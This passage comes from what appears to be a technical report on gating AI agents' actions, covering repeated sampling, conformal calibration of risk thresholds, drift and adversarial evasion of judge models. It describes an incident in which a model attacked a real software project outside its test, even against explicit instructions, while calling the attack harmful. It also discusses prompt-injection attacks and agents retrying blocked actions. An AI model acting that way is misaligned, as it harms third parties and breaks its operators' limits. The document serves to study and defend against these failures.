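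Much of the link came from one test, in which a model wrote an answer with incomplete reasoning and then judged it. Some of the apparent consistency may therefore have been a tendency to approve unfinished work, which would make a model a poor reviewer of its own actions.

A model can also judge correctly and still act wrongly. The UK government's AI Security Institute describes such a case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026). In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project unrelated to the test. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

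Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation with simulated tools, starting from the model's own summary of its work just before a key step of the attack. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

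After about four additions, most of the model's answers described the attack as harmful and out of bounds, but its conduct did not change. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every sample. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they described the attack as harmful when asked. This gap between the models' answers and their actions depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap. Opus 5.5, the only model that never attacked, may have held back partly because it suspected its alignment was being tested.

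If a gate had sampled Mythos 5's next step several times, every sample would have been an attack. Asking the model separately whether the action was harmful, and blocking it whenever the answer was "harmful", would have worked much better in the versions with more information. This is a point in favour of a separate check, since the model's answers were more cautious than its behaviour.

But the gate would have needed that extra information. Given the original summary, the model usually did not describe the attack as both harmful and out of bounds. Some of its reasons were also poor, such as taking a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although human developers keep such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that the model called the maintainer simulated more often as the task went on. A reviewer that works from the agent's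 own summary may therefore repeat the agent's mistake.

### Disagreement as a reason to stop

Disagreement between repeated answers is stronger evidence of error than agreement is of correctness. If a question has one right answer and 11 samples split six to five, at least five of them are wrong. If all 11 match, they may all be right or all be wrong. A split on whether an action is permitted is therefore a sound reason to hold the action and ask a person.

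Checking whether repeated answers agree is less likely to catch an error that the model makes consistently. If a model misreads an instruction in 80% of samples, the chance that at least one of 11 samples differs is 1 − 0.8^11, or 91%. If it misreads the instruction in 99% of samples, the chance falls to about 10%.

Disagreement also causes false blocks when several actions would be acceptable. For example, an agent may propose three different meeting times, all of them fine. Repeatedly asking whether one particular proposal is permitted avoids this problem better than comparing proposals, because the answer should be the same each time.

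Asking a different model can expose some errors that more samples from the same model would not. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Adding a probe on a second model raised the AUROC for detecting Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. But different models do not fail independently. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. The 60% and 9.6% figures are not directly comparable, because the first is based on single wrong answers and the second includes only cases where the second model repeated the error in every sample.

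Li and Long show that when the correct answer is unknown, agreement between repeated answers establishes only that the answer is stable. An operator therefore needs cases with known answers to learn how often a stable answer is right. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) combines repeated sampling with such cases to obtain a statistical guarantee.

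The email assistant's operator could ask a model several times whether a message contains personal data, and hold the message if the answers differ. Even if every answer is no, the message might still contain personal data, and the case for sending it is only as strong as the model's past accuracy on similar messages.

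## Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

In conformal calibration, the operator uses cases with known answers to choose a gate's threshold so that its average error provably stays within a set limit. The guarantee holds for any score, even a badly calibrated one, which makes this the strongest form of the statistical argument. But the method needs many such cases, and the average error can stay low while one kind of action goes almost unprotected.

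### How labelled cases set the threshold

Suppose a model gives each proposed action a risk score s from 0 to 1, and the gate allows the action when s is at or below a threshold τ. The operator gathers n past proposals, and people label each one harmful or harmless. For any τ, the operator can count the executed harms, meaning the harmful proposals that the gate would have allowed. The operator then chooses the largest τ that satisfies

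(1 / (n + 1)) × (executed harms + 1) ≤ δ

where δ is the risk budget. With 999 labelled proposals and a budget of 1%, the threshold can let through up to nine harms in the sample, since (9 + 1) / 1,000 = 1%.

The added 1 stands for the next proposal, which has no label yet and which the formula counts as an executed harm. The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that swapping the next proposal with any labelled one would not change their joint distribution. An operator who also knew the next case could choose the largest τ that kept the share of executed harms among all n + 1 cases within δ. Any of the cases would be equally likely to come last, so the last one would be an executed harm with probability at most δ. The real operator doesn't know the next case and counts it as an executed harm, which gives the same threshold or a lower one. Lowering the threshold never lets more harm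 through, so the bound still holds.

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) introduced this method for any bounded loss that never rises as the control gets stricter. The method gives the bound on average loss described earlier, which statisticians call a marginal guarantee.

### A gate for phone actions

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. A model called the Guardian scores the risk of each proposed action, given the user's goal, the screen and the recent history. Actions that score at or below the calibrated threshold run automatically. The rest go to a second model, which recommends aborting, asking the user to confirm, or having the agent reconsider. The user's original goal stays fixed, and the Guardian treats text on the screen as evidence, never as an instruction.

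To test the system, Feng and colleagues built Phone-Harm, a benchmark of 150 harmful and 150 benign tasks. In the harmful tasks, the user asks for something harmful, the screen shows text meant to redirect the agent, or the agent makes a plausible mistake such as choosing the wrong recipient. People wrote the tasks and labelled individual steps, using only what was visible before each action ran. The table compares CORA on the harmful tasks with AutoGLM, an existing phone agent, and two simpler gates around AutoGLM.

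| | AutoGLM, no gate | With hand-written triggers | With a model as critic | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 3.6% | 24.4% | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| Tasks with the right intervention | 44% | 47% | 46% | 80% |
| Intervention F1 | 40% | 56% | 44% | 85% |
| Over-intervention rate | 2% | 46% | 4% | 19% |

Intervention F1 is high only when a gate catches most harmful cases and most of its interventions are justified. CORA scored far higher on this measure than the others, but its harm rate was slightly higher than that of AutoGLM with no gate. Feng and colleagues argue that the harm rate alone is misleading because an agent can keep it low by doing very little. GPT-5 had a harm rate of 0.4% but made the right intervention on only 38% of tasks.

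CORA rarely interrupted the benign tasks, with an over-intervention rate of 0.4%. It did worse on MobileRisk, an outside benchmark, where it missed 24% of unsafe cases and flagged 54% of safe ones.

None of these figures directly tests the guarantee, because Feng and colleagues calibrated the threshold on separate data and kept Phone-Harm as an outside test, so its tasks need not be exchangeable with the calibration cases. In a closer test on a held-out pool of 1,075 cases, the calibrated threshold stayed well within a 5% budget and gave a better trade-off than any of the five fixed thresholds they tried.

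### The price in labelled cases

Even if the gate lets through no harm in the sample, the left side of the formula is still 1 / (n + 1), which is within the budget δ only if n is at least 1/δ − 1. A budget of 1% therefore requires at least 99 labelled cases, 0.1% requires at least 999, and one in a million requires at least 999,999. With fewer cases, no threshold satisfies the formula, and the gate has to block everything.

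A better model does not lower this minimum, which depends only on the number of cases. Even a perfect risk score would need 999,999 of them. Labelling that many at one minute each would take one person about eight years of full-time work. The 1,075 cases in the CORA test could support a budget of about one in a thousand at best.

This makes conformal calibration practical for actions where a 1% error rate is tolerable, such as a $50 refund. It offers little for a $10 million transfer, where the expected-loss rule required a risk below one in a million.

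### A share of all proposals

CORA's formula bounds the probability that a proposal is both harmful and executed. Feng and colleagues describe a 1% budget as keeping harm to 1% of the actions that run automatically, which is a stronger claim than the formula supports. Suppose the gate allows 100 of 1,000 proposals, and 10 of those 100 are harmful. The harmful actions that ran are 1% of all proposals, which meets the budget, but 10% of the actions that ran.

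The same formula can also make a gate useless when harmful actions are rare. If one email in 500 breaks the assistant's personal-data rule, the rate of executed harm is 0.2% without a gate. A budget of 1% would then usually set the threshold so high that the gate misses every leak, even though the guarantee still holds.

To hold the miss rate to 1% in this way, the operator must set the budget at 1% of 0.2%, or one in 50,000, which takes at least 49,999 labelled emails. Calibrating on forbidden emails alone gives the same protection more directly. That takes at least 99 forbidden emails, but finding them in ordinary traffic means labelling about 49,500 emails. Writing artificial leaks takes less work, although the guarantee then covers only leaks like the artificial ones.

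### Bounding the miss rate

Ray calibrates on forbidden actions alone and proves a bound for a run of up to H actions. If the calibration holds the miss rate to δ/H, the probability that any forbidden action gets through during the run is at most δ, because each action adds at most δ/H to the total risk. To keep that probability to 1% over 50 actions, the miss rate must be at most 0.02%, which requires at least 4,999 labelled violations. The bound is again an average over runs and calibration samples.

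Ray then calibrated 23 model judges on 132 short texts from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in the material an agent reads. The texts were 97 ordinary user requests and 35 attackers' goals, which counted as violations. All 132 were instructions rather than the tool calls a real gate would check. In each of 500 trials, Ray split the texts in half, set each judge's threshold on one half and tested it on the other. With a budget of 5% for a single action, every judge's threshold blocked everything.

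That result follows from the sample size alone. Each half contained 17 or 18 violations, and a 5% budget requires at least 19. Even a judge that scored every violation above every harmless request would have blocked everything.

With a budget of 10%, most judges could allow some requests. Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless requests, with an interval of 66% to 90%. Sample size matters here too. With 17 or 18 violations, the rule sets the threshold at the lowest violation score in the calibration half, so the gate has to block anything that scores at least as high as the least suspicious-looking violation. With 199 violations, the rule would use the 20th-lowest score, and one unusual case would affect the threshold much less.

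A weak judge can meet the same bound as a strong one, but it blocks more acceptable actions. On 60 hand-picked tool calls, again with a 10% budget, Ray found that a Qwen2.5 judge with 3 billion parameters blocked 58% of acceptable actions, while the 7-billion-parameter version blocked 3%. Both kept their average miss rate below 7%. The 3% figure is probably optimistic for real traffic, because the set is small and the 7B judge separated acceptable from unacceptable actions almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98).

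### Calibrating repeated answers

Operators can calibrate agreement between repeated answers in the same way. In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, Mouzouni asks a model each question ten times and ranks the distinct answers by how often they appear. The method uses labelled questions to measure how far down the ranking the first acceptable answer tends to be. If a 10% error budget requires including the second-ranked answer, the system returns the two most common answers to each new question. When the list would have to extend past the answers the model gave, the system flags that an acceptable answer may be missing. On average, at least 90% of the lists contain an acceptable answer or carry the flag.

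This is less useful for a gate than it sounds, because a list with both "yes" and "no" satisfies the guarantee without settling whether the action is permitted, so the gate has to hold the action. The system also raises the flag on easy questions when the calibrated list length is two, because if all ten answers agree, there is no second answer to list. On the three benchmarks where GPT-4.1 needed a list of two, the flag appeared on 72% to 90% of questions.

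Mouzouni also reports a reliability level, which estimates how often the most common answer alone is acceptable. Across five models and five benchmarks, it ranged from 66.5% for GPT-4.1-nano on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, to 96.8% for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. GPT-4.1 also graded the TruthfulQA answers, so the top figure depends on how it graded its own answers. Even if that figure is accurate, the most common answer is wrong for about three in 100 questions, and the reliability level doesn't identify which ones.

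The same study tested an alternative, a single call to a model that judges each answer. In this role, GPT-4.1 approved between 38% and 94% of wrong answers. Even 38% would be a very poor miss rate for a gate. The 94% comes from only 32 wrong answers to school mathematics problems, but the judge, which could not run programs, also approved 93% of failing ones. A majority vote over up to 20 calls barely changed its approval rate on the one benchmark where Mouzouni reports the comparison.

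These judgements used a fixed, uncalibrated cut-off of 0.5. Conformal calibration would have shown that this was too lenient, because the labelled mistakes would have required a much stricter threshold. That is an advantage over relying on a judge's own standard of safety, even if the stricter threshold would have blocked much good work.

### What the average leaves out

An operator usually calibrates once and then uses that threshold for months, so a guarantee that holds on average over many possible calibration samples may not be enough. Mouzouni calculates that, for scores without ties, a threshold set with 50 calibration cases and a 10% error budget has a true error rate above 15% about one time in nine.

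A larger calibration set reduces the risk that a particular sample produces a threshold with too high an error rate. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives a formula for this risk. By that formula, if a gate's threshold lets through none of about 300 labelled violations, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 1%. Guaranteeing a 1% miss rate only on average across calibration samples takes 99 labelled violations.

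Extra data of the same kind does not help when errors concentrate in one group of cases, such as the Welsh emails in the earlier example. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens inside a single tool call. An email request has several fields, and text from a web page may influence the body but should never decide the recipient. The body and other harmless fields far outnumber the recipients, so the average error rate can stay low while the gate fails on the field that matters most.

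If one type of field makes up a share p of all fields, a budget δ for the average error rate allows an error rate of up to δ/p in that type. In Rahman and colleagues' data, 12% of fields specified an action's target, such as a recipient or an account, so a 1% budget could allow errors in about 8% of these target fields. The effect was more extreme on InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted attacks. A gate calibrated to a 10% average budget had an overall error rate of only 2.9%, but it let through every target field that an attacker had changed.

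### Why no method covers every case

Ideally, the bound would hold for each individual action, so that a good average could not hide poor results for some group. Vovk proved that no useful bound of this kind is possible without assumptions about how the data arise. The theorem covers methods that return a set of possible labels and guarantee that, for each input, the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − δ. For almost every input that is not expected to recur, such a method must include each possible label with probability at least 1 − δ.

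For a gate, the possible labels are "forbidden" and "acceptable", and the gate allows an action only when the set excludes "forbidden". With δ at 1%, the gate could allow almost any new action at most 1% of the time, however harmless it was, because no finite sample can rule out that the action being judged is an exception. Even after thousands of harmless emails about invoices, the next one could be a leak. Ruling that out requires an assumption, such as that similar emails carry similar risks, and the guarantee then depends on that assumption being true.

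One compromise is to limit the error rate in every group above a certain size. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) examines this for numerical predictions, such as how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. A simple way to keep errors to 5% in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients is to lower the overall limit to 0.5%. Even if all the errors fall in one such group, they affect at most 5% of it.

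This approach is demanding, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better without further assumptions. Suppose the email assistant's operator wants a miss rate of at most 1% in every conceivable group that makes up at least 1% of forbidden emails. Tightening the overall budget this way reduces it to 0.01%, which requires at least 9,999 labelled violations. Smaller groups would still have no such protection.

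### Bounds for named groups

The impossibility results do not rule out guarantees for groups that the operator names in advance. Vovk describes dividing the cases into categories and calibrating a separate threshold for each. Ray's calibration on violations alone is an example of this method, with "forbidden" as the category. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists the method among several partial ways around the impossibility result.

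Rahman and colleagues gave each type of field its own threshold and budget. They tested this on recorded runs of six models, with a 2% budget for target fields. Errors in those fields stayed at or below 0.3%, even with a fairly weak detector (AUROC 0.71). But when the gate rejected every flagged call, the share of completed tasks fell from 35% with no defence to 10%. Restoring flagged fields to a trusted value, where one was available, raised the share to 25%.

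Each category also needs enough data of its own. Depending on the model, the calibration sets held 145 to 531 target fields, which was enough for a 1% budget, but at most 22 credential fields, such as passwords, and sometimes none. Rahman and colleagues therefore had to pool credentials with other high-risk fields. This gives a guarantee for the pool, but only a much looser one for credentials alone. The rarest and most dangerous actions often have the fewest labelled examples, so this problem will be common.

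An operator can only protect groups that someone has thought of. If nobody makes Welsh emails a category, a gate can miss every leak in them and still meet the budget for every category on the list.

### Calibrating whole runs

Harm can also build up over several steps that each look harmless. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a private certificate, copies part of it into a note and later emails the note outside the organisation. Even if the gate's developers label the final step correctly, dividing by the number of steps makes the error rate look small. A 20-step run that leaks the certificate once has a harmful-step rate of only 5%.

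They solve this by treating the whole run as one case. They replay recorded runs, stop each at the first action whose score exceeds the threshold, and check whether any harm from a predefined list happened before that point. The usual formula then sets the threshold, with n as the number of runs. This bounds the probability of harm per run without dividing the budget by H, as Ray also proves. A 1% budget requires at least 99 complete runs, whereas the step-by-step method requires at least 4,999 violations for a run of 50 actions.

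Yu and colleagues tested this on 984 recorded AgentDojo runs from each of two Qwen models with 14 billion parameters. A gate calibrated on the harmful-step rate met its budget but was nearly useless. At three of the four reported settings, harm occurred in as many runs as with no gate (13.3%, 13.3% and 22.5%). Gates calibrated on whole runs kept average harm per run within the budget, but at strict budgets they did so by stopping almost every run, especially with the newer model.

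Replaying recorded runs gives correct results only if the gate's first intervention ends the run. If the gate blocks one action and lets the agent try something else, the rest of the run may differ from the recording. Ray saw this in live tests, where gates prevented many attacks but a few attacks succeeded only because a gate had intervened. An operator who wants the agent to continue after a block must therefore calibrate on runs that include the gate's interventions.

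### Staying close to a safe policy

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an agent with an acceptable safety record and limits how far a new agent may depart from it. Each agent follows a policy, which gives the probability of every action in every situation. The new policy can make some actions more likely than the old one did, but the method caps the ratio of the two probabilities. If the new policy chooses an action with probability 30% and the old one with probability 10%, the ratio is 3.

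The method sets the cap using labelled data from the old policy. It estimates the harm the new policy would cause by reweighting this data, so that an action the new policy would take three times as often counts three times as much. It starts with a cap that keeps the agent close to the old policy, then loosens it while the estimated risk plus a safety margin stays within the budget. When the agent runs, the system draws actions and rejects some at random so that the rest respect the cap.

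This extends the guarantee to cases where a looser setting does not always mean more harm, which the standard proof does not cover. It also removes the need to let an untested agent cause harm to collect examples. Prinster and colleagues tried the method on medical questions, on choosing which data to collect, and on designing biological molecules. In the molecule task, moderate limits on risk sometimes improved results because the system wasted fewer trials on designs that could not work.

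For an agent with tools, the approach works best for gradual changes, such as an updated model doing the same job. An action the old policy would never have taken has an infinite ratio, so no finite cap allows it. An operator who gives the assistant its first payment tool therefore has no safe record to start from. The method also requires the exact probabilities that both policies assign to an action, which are not available for many commercial models. Its bound again holds only on average over situations.

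## Many actions, changed conditions and attackers

A gate with a low miss rate in testing can still let through a lot of harm in use. An agent may take thousands of actions, its tools and users change, and some people will try to evade the gate. A calibrated threshold's guarantee only partly covers these problems, because it assumes future cases resemble the labelled ones.

### How small risks add up

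Suppose a share q of an agent's proposals are harmful and the gate misses a share β of those. Each proposal then leads to harm with probability qβ. If the proposals are independent, all H of them pass without harm with probability (1 − qβ)^H, so

P(at least one harmful action) = 1 − (1 − qβ)^H

If an agent makes one harmful proposal in 1,000 (q = 0.001) and a gate misses 10% of them (β = 0.1), each proposal has a one in 10,000 chance of leading to a harmful action. Over 10,000 proposals, the chance of at least one harmful action is about 63%. Reducing that to 1% would require a miss rate of about 0.1%, a hundred times lower.

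How fast H grows depends on whose risk is being measured. One person whose assistant takes ten actions a day reaches 10,000 actions in almost three years, but a company with 1,000 such users gets there in a day. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) applies the same reasoning to aircraft. Even a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

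Real errors are rarely independent. An agent that misreads one instruction might send fifty bad emails because of it. This clustering lowers the chance of any harm, but the expected number of harmful actions is still Hqβ, which is 1 in the example above.

Dependence also limits what a second gate adds. If two gates each miss 1% of forbidden actions and their failures are independent, only 0.01% get past both. Ray shows that without independence the figure could be anything from 0 to 1%. Littlewood and Strigini explain that when one of two separately written programs fails on an input, the other is more likely to fail on it too, because some inputs are harder than others. In the experiments they cite, using several versions of a program improved reliability, but by much less than independent failures would have allowed.

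### What a clean test can show

Suppose a gate catches all n harmful proposals in a test. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is why a 1% bound took about 300 labelled violations in the previous section, and a bound of one in a million takes three million. A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

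The same arithmetic applies to hours of operation. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once per billion hours, engineers would have to run it for three billion hours (about 340,000 years) without a failure.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written at NASA, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

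Fixing bugs during testing and extrapolating the improvement does not help enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

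Littlewood and Strigini also asked what someone with no prior opinion about a system should believe after watching it run for t₀ hours without a failure. Under their model, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system runs for 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance that it will run for another 1,000 without one, and about a 0.1% chance that it will run for another million. Anyone who wants to be more confident than that needs a very strong additional reason to trust the system, such as a simple design. In one example, an observer who can test for only 1,000 hours must already believe that the median time to failure is a million hours to believe it afterward.

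Butler and Finelli allow one exception: testing can demonstrate very low failure rates if a system receives inputs slowly in use but engineers can test it quickly. For a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second per test, their estimate of the testing time drops to 16 days. An AI agent's payment gate is closer to this case than to flight software, because it may receive only a few dozen payments a day and can check recorded ones in parallel.

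Labelling is a bigger obstacle for such a gate than running time. Someone has to decide whether each verdict was right, and the test cases have to represent real use. Bounding the miss rate at one in a million still requires three million harmful proposals that people have labelled correctly. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes a similar tension in IEC 61508, an international safety standard that highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

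### What 270 million miles can show

Some AI systems collect enough experience to estimate an accident rate. Waymo's driverless taxis had covered more than 270 million miles by the end of June 2026. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that by the company's own comparison, the taxis had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury than human drivers, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or worse. On its safety page, Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, or 87 fewer, which implies about 7 crashes compared with about 94 expected from the human benchmark. That difference is far too large to be due to chance.

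This is strong evidence about harms that human drivers cause fairly often. An earlier study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, covered 56.7 million miles. It examined three established measures that this mileage was large enough to test: any reported injury, airbag deployment, and suspected serious injury or worse.

For rarer harms, even 270 million miles is not much data. If human drivers cause some kind of crash once per 100 million miles, they would cause 2.7 on average over 270 million miles, and about 7% of the time they would cause none. Even if Waymo's cars caused none over that distance, the result would fall just short of showing, at the usual 95% level, that they cause fewer of these crashes than human drivers.

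The record also comes from particular software in particular places. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so a different system may have driven the older miles. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also caution that the cars drive only on roads mapped in advance.

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three had entered an active construction closure, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. Similar incidents in May had led to corrective measures, but its cars kept entering construction zones. The overall injury rate stayed low while the cars repeatedly failed in one kind of situation.

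Few operators of software agents could assemble a comparable record. An injury crash usually leads to a police report, but if an assistant sends an address to the wrong person, the mistake may go unnoticed.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Developers can sometimes forecast failures that are too rare to appear in a test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each test query is to produce an unwanted behaviour, instead of counting how often the behaviour appears. A query that produces the behaviour once in 10,000 tries will almost always look safe in a single try, but its probability still shows how close the model is to failing.

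The largest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows, so a developer can extrapolate to many more queries. Jones and colleagues predicted several behaviours this way, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis, across up to three orders of magnitude of query volume. For example, a developer could test 1,000 queries and forecast the results for a million.

That improves on the rule of three, which gives an upper bound but no forecast. But the forecast depends on the trend continuing and on later queries resembling the tested ones, so it is of little use for a new group of users or an attacker who searches for the worst query.

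Operators may also want examples of a rare failure, for instance to calibrate a gate. *PosteriorBench* (2026) measures how efficiently different methods can produce realistic examples of a chosen behaviour. No training method from earlier work beat a simple baseline, which samples the model until the behaviour appears, then trains the model on those examples. If a behaviour appears once in a million transcripts, this baseline needs about a million samples to find each training example.

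### When the cases change

A calibrated threshold can fail when the mix of forbidden actions changes, even if the gate stays the same. Suppose 90% of the assistant's forbidden emails are obvious leaks, of which the gate misses 0.1%, and 10% are subtle ones, of which it misses 9%. The overall miss rate is just under 1%. Then a new department starts using the assistant, and half of the forbidden emails are now subtle. The miss rate rises to about 4.6%, although the gate still misses the same share of each kind.

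A new tool or model version can do the same. An updated model may write in a more polished style that the risk scorer rates as less risky, so leaks fall below the old threshold. In each case the new proposals no longer come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, which breaks exchangeability.

If the operator knows how the mix has changed, reweighting the calibration data can correct for it. In the email example, the operator would give each subtle leak a weight of five and each obvious one a weight of about 0.56, then choose a new threshold. This works only because the data already contain some subtle leaks. Reweighting can't account for a kind of leak that is missing from the data.

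Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, build a version of this for agents that look up documents and call tools. They calibrate on whole runs and give more weight to past runs that resemble the current ones. If w_i is the weight of run i and the weights sum to 1, the effective sample size is

n_eff = 1 / Σ_i w_i²

With 1,000 equally weighted runs, the effective sample size, n_eff, is 1,000. If ten of those runs share all the weight equally, n_eff is 10, and the threshold depends on very little evidence.

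Their bound on the risk after a change is δ + L × W, where W is the distance between the current runs and the reweighted past ones, and L is how quickly risk can change with that distance. The operator has to estimate both W and L. In a simulated test with worse document retrieval and noisier tools, the median safety margin for drift and sample size was 67.5 percentage points, against a risk budget of 8%. Opoku and Banahene use such a margin as a warning that the calibration data no longer fit, and do not claim an exact guarantee.

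They also tested the method on a running agent that answered questions from public text passages and sometimes used a counting tool. The agent used fixed programs instead of a commercial language model. Halfway through, the tasks became much harder. A threshold calibrated on whole runs but not adjusted for the change let failed answers through in 22.9% of runs, almost three times the 8% budget. A threshold based only on the final answer did worse, at 35.5%. The full method reduced this to 5.5%, but it stopped 86% of runs.

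That high rate of intervention is partly reasonable, because about 90% of the final answers in the harder half were wrong. But by the study's definition, the 5.5% is a share of all runs, including those the gate stopped. Only about 14% of runs went ahead, which implies that about 40% of those failed.

The drift theorem would probably not have guaranteed even the 5.5%. For 95% confidence, it requires the operator to lower the budget by √(ln(m / 0.05) / (2 × n_eff)), where m is the number of candidate thresholds and n_eff is the effective sample size, which averaged 321 in this test. With 20 candidate thresholds, the reduction is about 9.7 percentage points, which is more than the whole budget.

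*ToolChain-CRC* also includes an alarm that the operator can check after every step. It works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the risk exceeds the budget. If the risk is within budget, the bets do not make money on average, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The alarm goes off at $20, so the chance of a false alarm is also at most 5%, however often the operator checks.

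The limit applies only to false alarms, so a real alarm can still come late. The gambler has to win several bets before the alarm sounds, and each win is a sign that something has already gone wrong. That may be soon enough if the mistakes can be reversed, but if a transfer can't be recalled, the alarm is useful mainly for protecting later transfers.

Drift measures also depend on which features of a run the operator compares. If the operator leaves out a feature that matters, such as whether a tool has begun to return stale account data, the drift score can stay low while the risk rises. When the score is high, Opoku and Banahene recommend that the system abstain more often, send cases to people, or wait for fresh calibration runs.

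### What an agent does after a block

The gate can change the mix of actions it has to check, because an agent whose action is blocked may give up, ask the user or try another way. If the agent tries ten variations of a forbidden action, and the gate misses each one independently with probability 10%, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

In Ray's 949 test episodes, the strict gate described earlier cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 but stopped 78% of the agent's calls. In one group of 560 office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, but the strict gate stopped 85% of calls and cut the share of completed tasks from 26% to 16%. Across all episodes, a lighter gate stopped 12% of calls and reduced successful attacks from 45 to 30, a drop too small to distinguish reliably from chance.

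Ray then reran the 389 episodes in the three groups of tasks where attacks had succeeded, this time matching each episode with its counterpart:

| | Stricter gate | Lighter gate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded only without the gate | 34 | 29 |
| Attack succeeded only with the gate | 5 | 22 |

With the lighter gate, new attacks almost cancelled out the ones it prevented. Ray attributes the new attacks to the gate, since an agent whose call is blocked may try something else that ends in another attack. Some may be noise, however, because outcomes also varied somewhat between runs without a gate. The same 389 episodes had 45 successful attacks in the original ungated run and 38 in the rerun.

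Ray proves that recordings of an agent without a gate cannot show how well a gate will work. Two assistants could behave identically as long as nothing stops them, but differ when a gate blocks an email with a confidential attachment. One reports the problem to its user, and the other tries to upload the file somewhere. Their ungated recordings would be the same, so no analysis of those recordings could show which assistant the operator has.

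A gate can do better if it keeps track of what it has blocked. Ray illustrates this with a two-step model. The agent's first proposal gets a high risk score 40% of the time. It is a violation 80% of the time when the score is high and 20% of the time when the score is low. If the gate blocks it, the agent makes a second proposal, which always gets the same low score. But the second proposal is a violation 60% of the time if the first had a high score and 2% of the time if the first had a low one.

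With the risk held to 5%, the best gate with a full memory wrongly blocks an average of 0.55 acceptable proposals per run. The best gate that uses only the current score and the step number blocks 0.86, and the best gate that applies the same rule to the score at every step blocks 1.14. These numbers are invented, but the reason for the difference is general. A harmless-looking request means something different when it follows a suspicious one.

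### When someone attacks the gate

A calibration sample shows how often a gate misses the forbidden actions that usually come up. But an attacker can choose actions deliberately, so if the gate misses one unusual phrasing, the attacker can use it every time.

Ray models an attacker who can alter what the judge reads, within some limit, but not the action itself. Let η be the largest increase in the miss rate that such an attacker can cause at any threshold. Calibration holds the average miss rate per action to δ/H, so under attack it is at most δ/H + η. Adding this up over H actions gives

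risk ≤ min(1, δ + Hη)

In Ray's test, altered input raised the miss rate by 0.2 to 0.6 for 8 of 11 model judges. At H = 20, even an increase of 0.2 makes Hη equal to 4, so the bound is capped at 1 and provides no guarantee. With the same increase, the bound already reaches 1 at five actions.

The actual risk can be high, not just the bound on it. Suppose an attacker gets the agent to make 20 forbidden proposals and raises the gate's miss rate from 5% to 25%. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least one proposal gets through is 1 − 0.75^20, or about 99.7%.

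A safety margin can restore the guarantee if η is smaller than δ/H. The operator then calibrates to a miss rate of δ/H − η instead of δ/H, so the attacker can raise it to at most δ/H. With a budget of 10% over 20 actions, δ/H is 0.5%. If η were 0.3%, the operator would calibrate to 0.2%, which takes at least 499 labelled violations instead of 199. The gate would also block more acceptable actions. The increases Ray measured were 40 to 120 times too large for this to work.

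Even for a sturdier judge, someone would have to verify that η is small, which is hard to do by testing. Each attack testers try gives only a lower bound on η, because a better attack may exist. The rule of three doesn't help either, because it assumes that future cases arrive at random.

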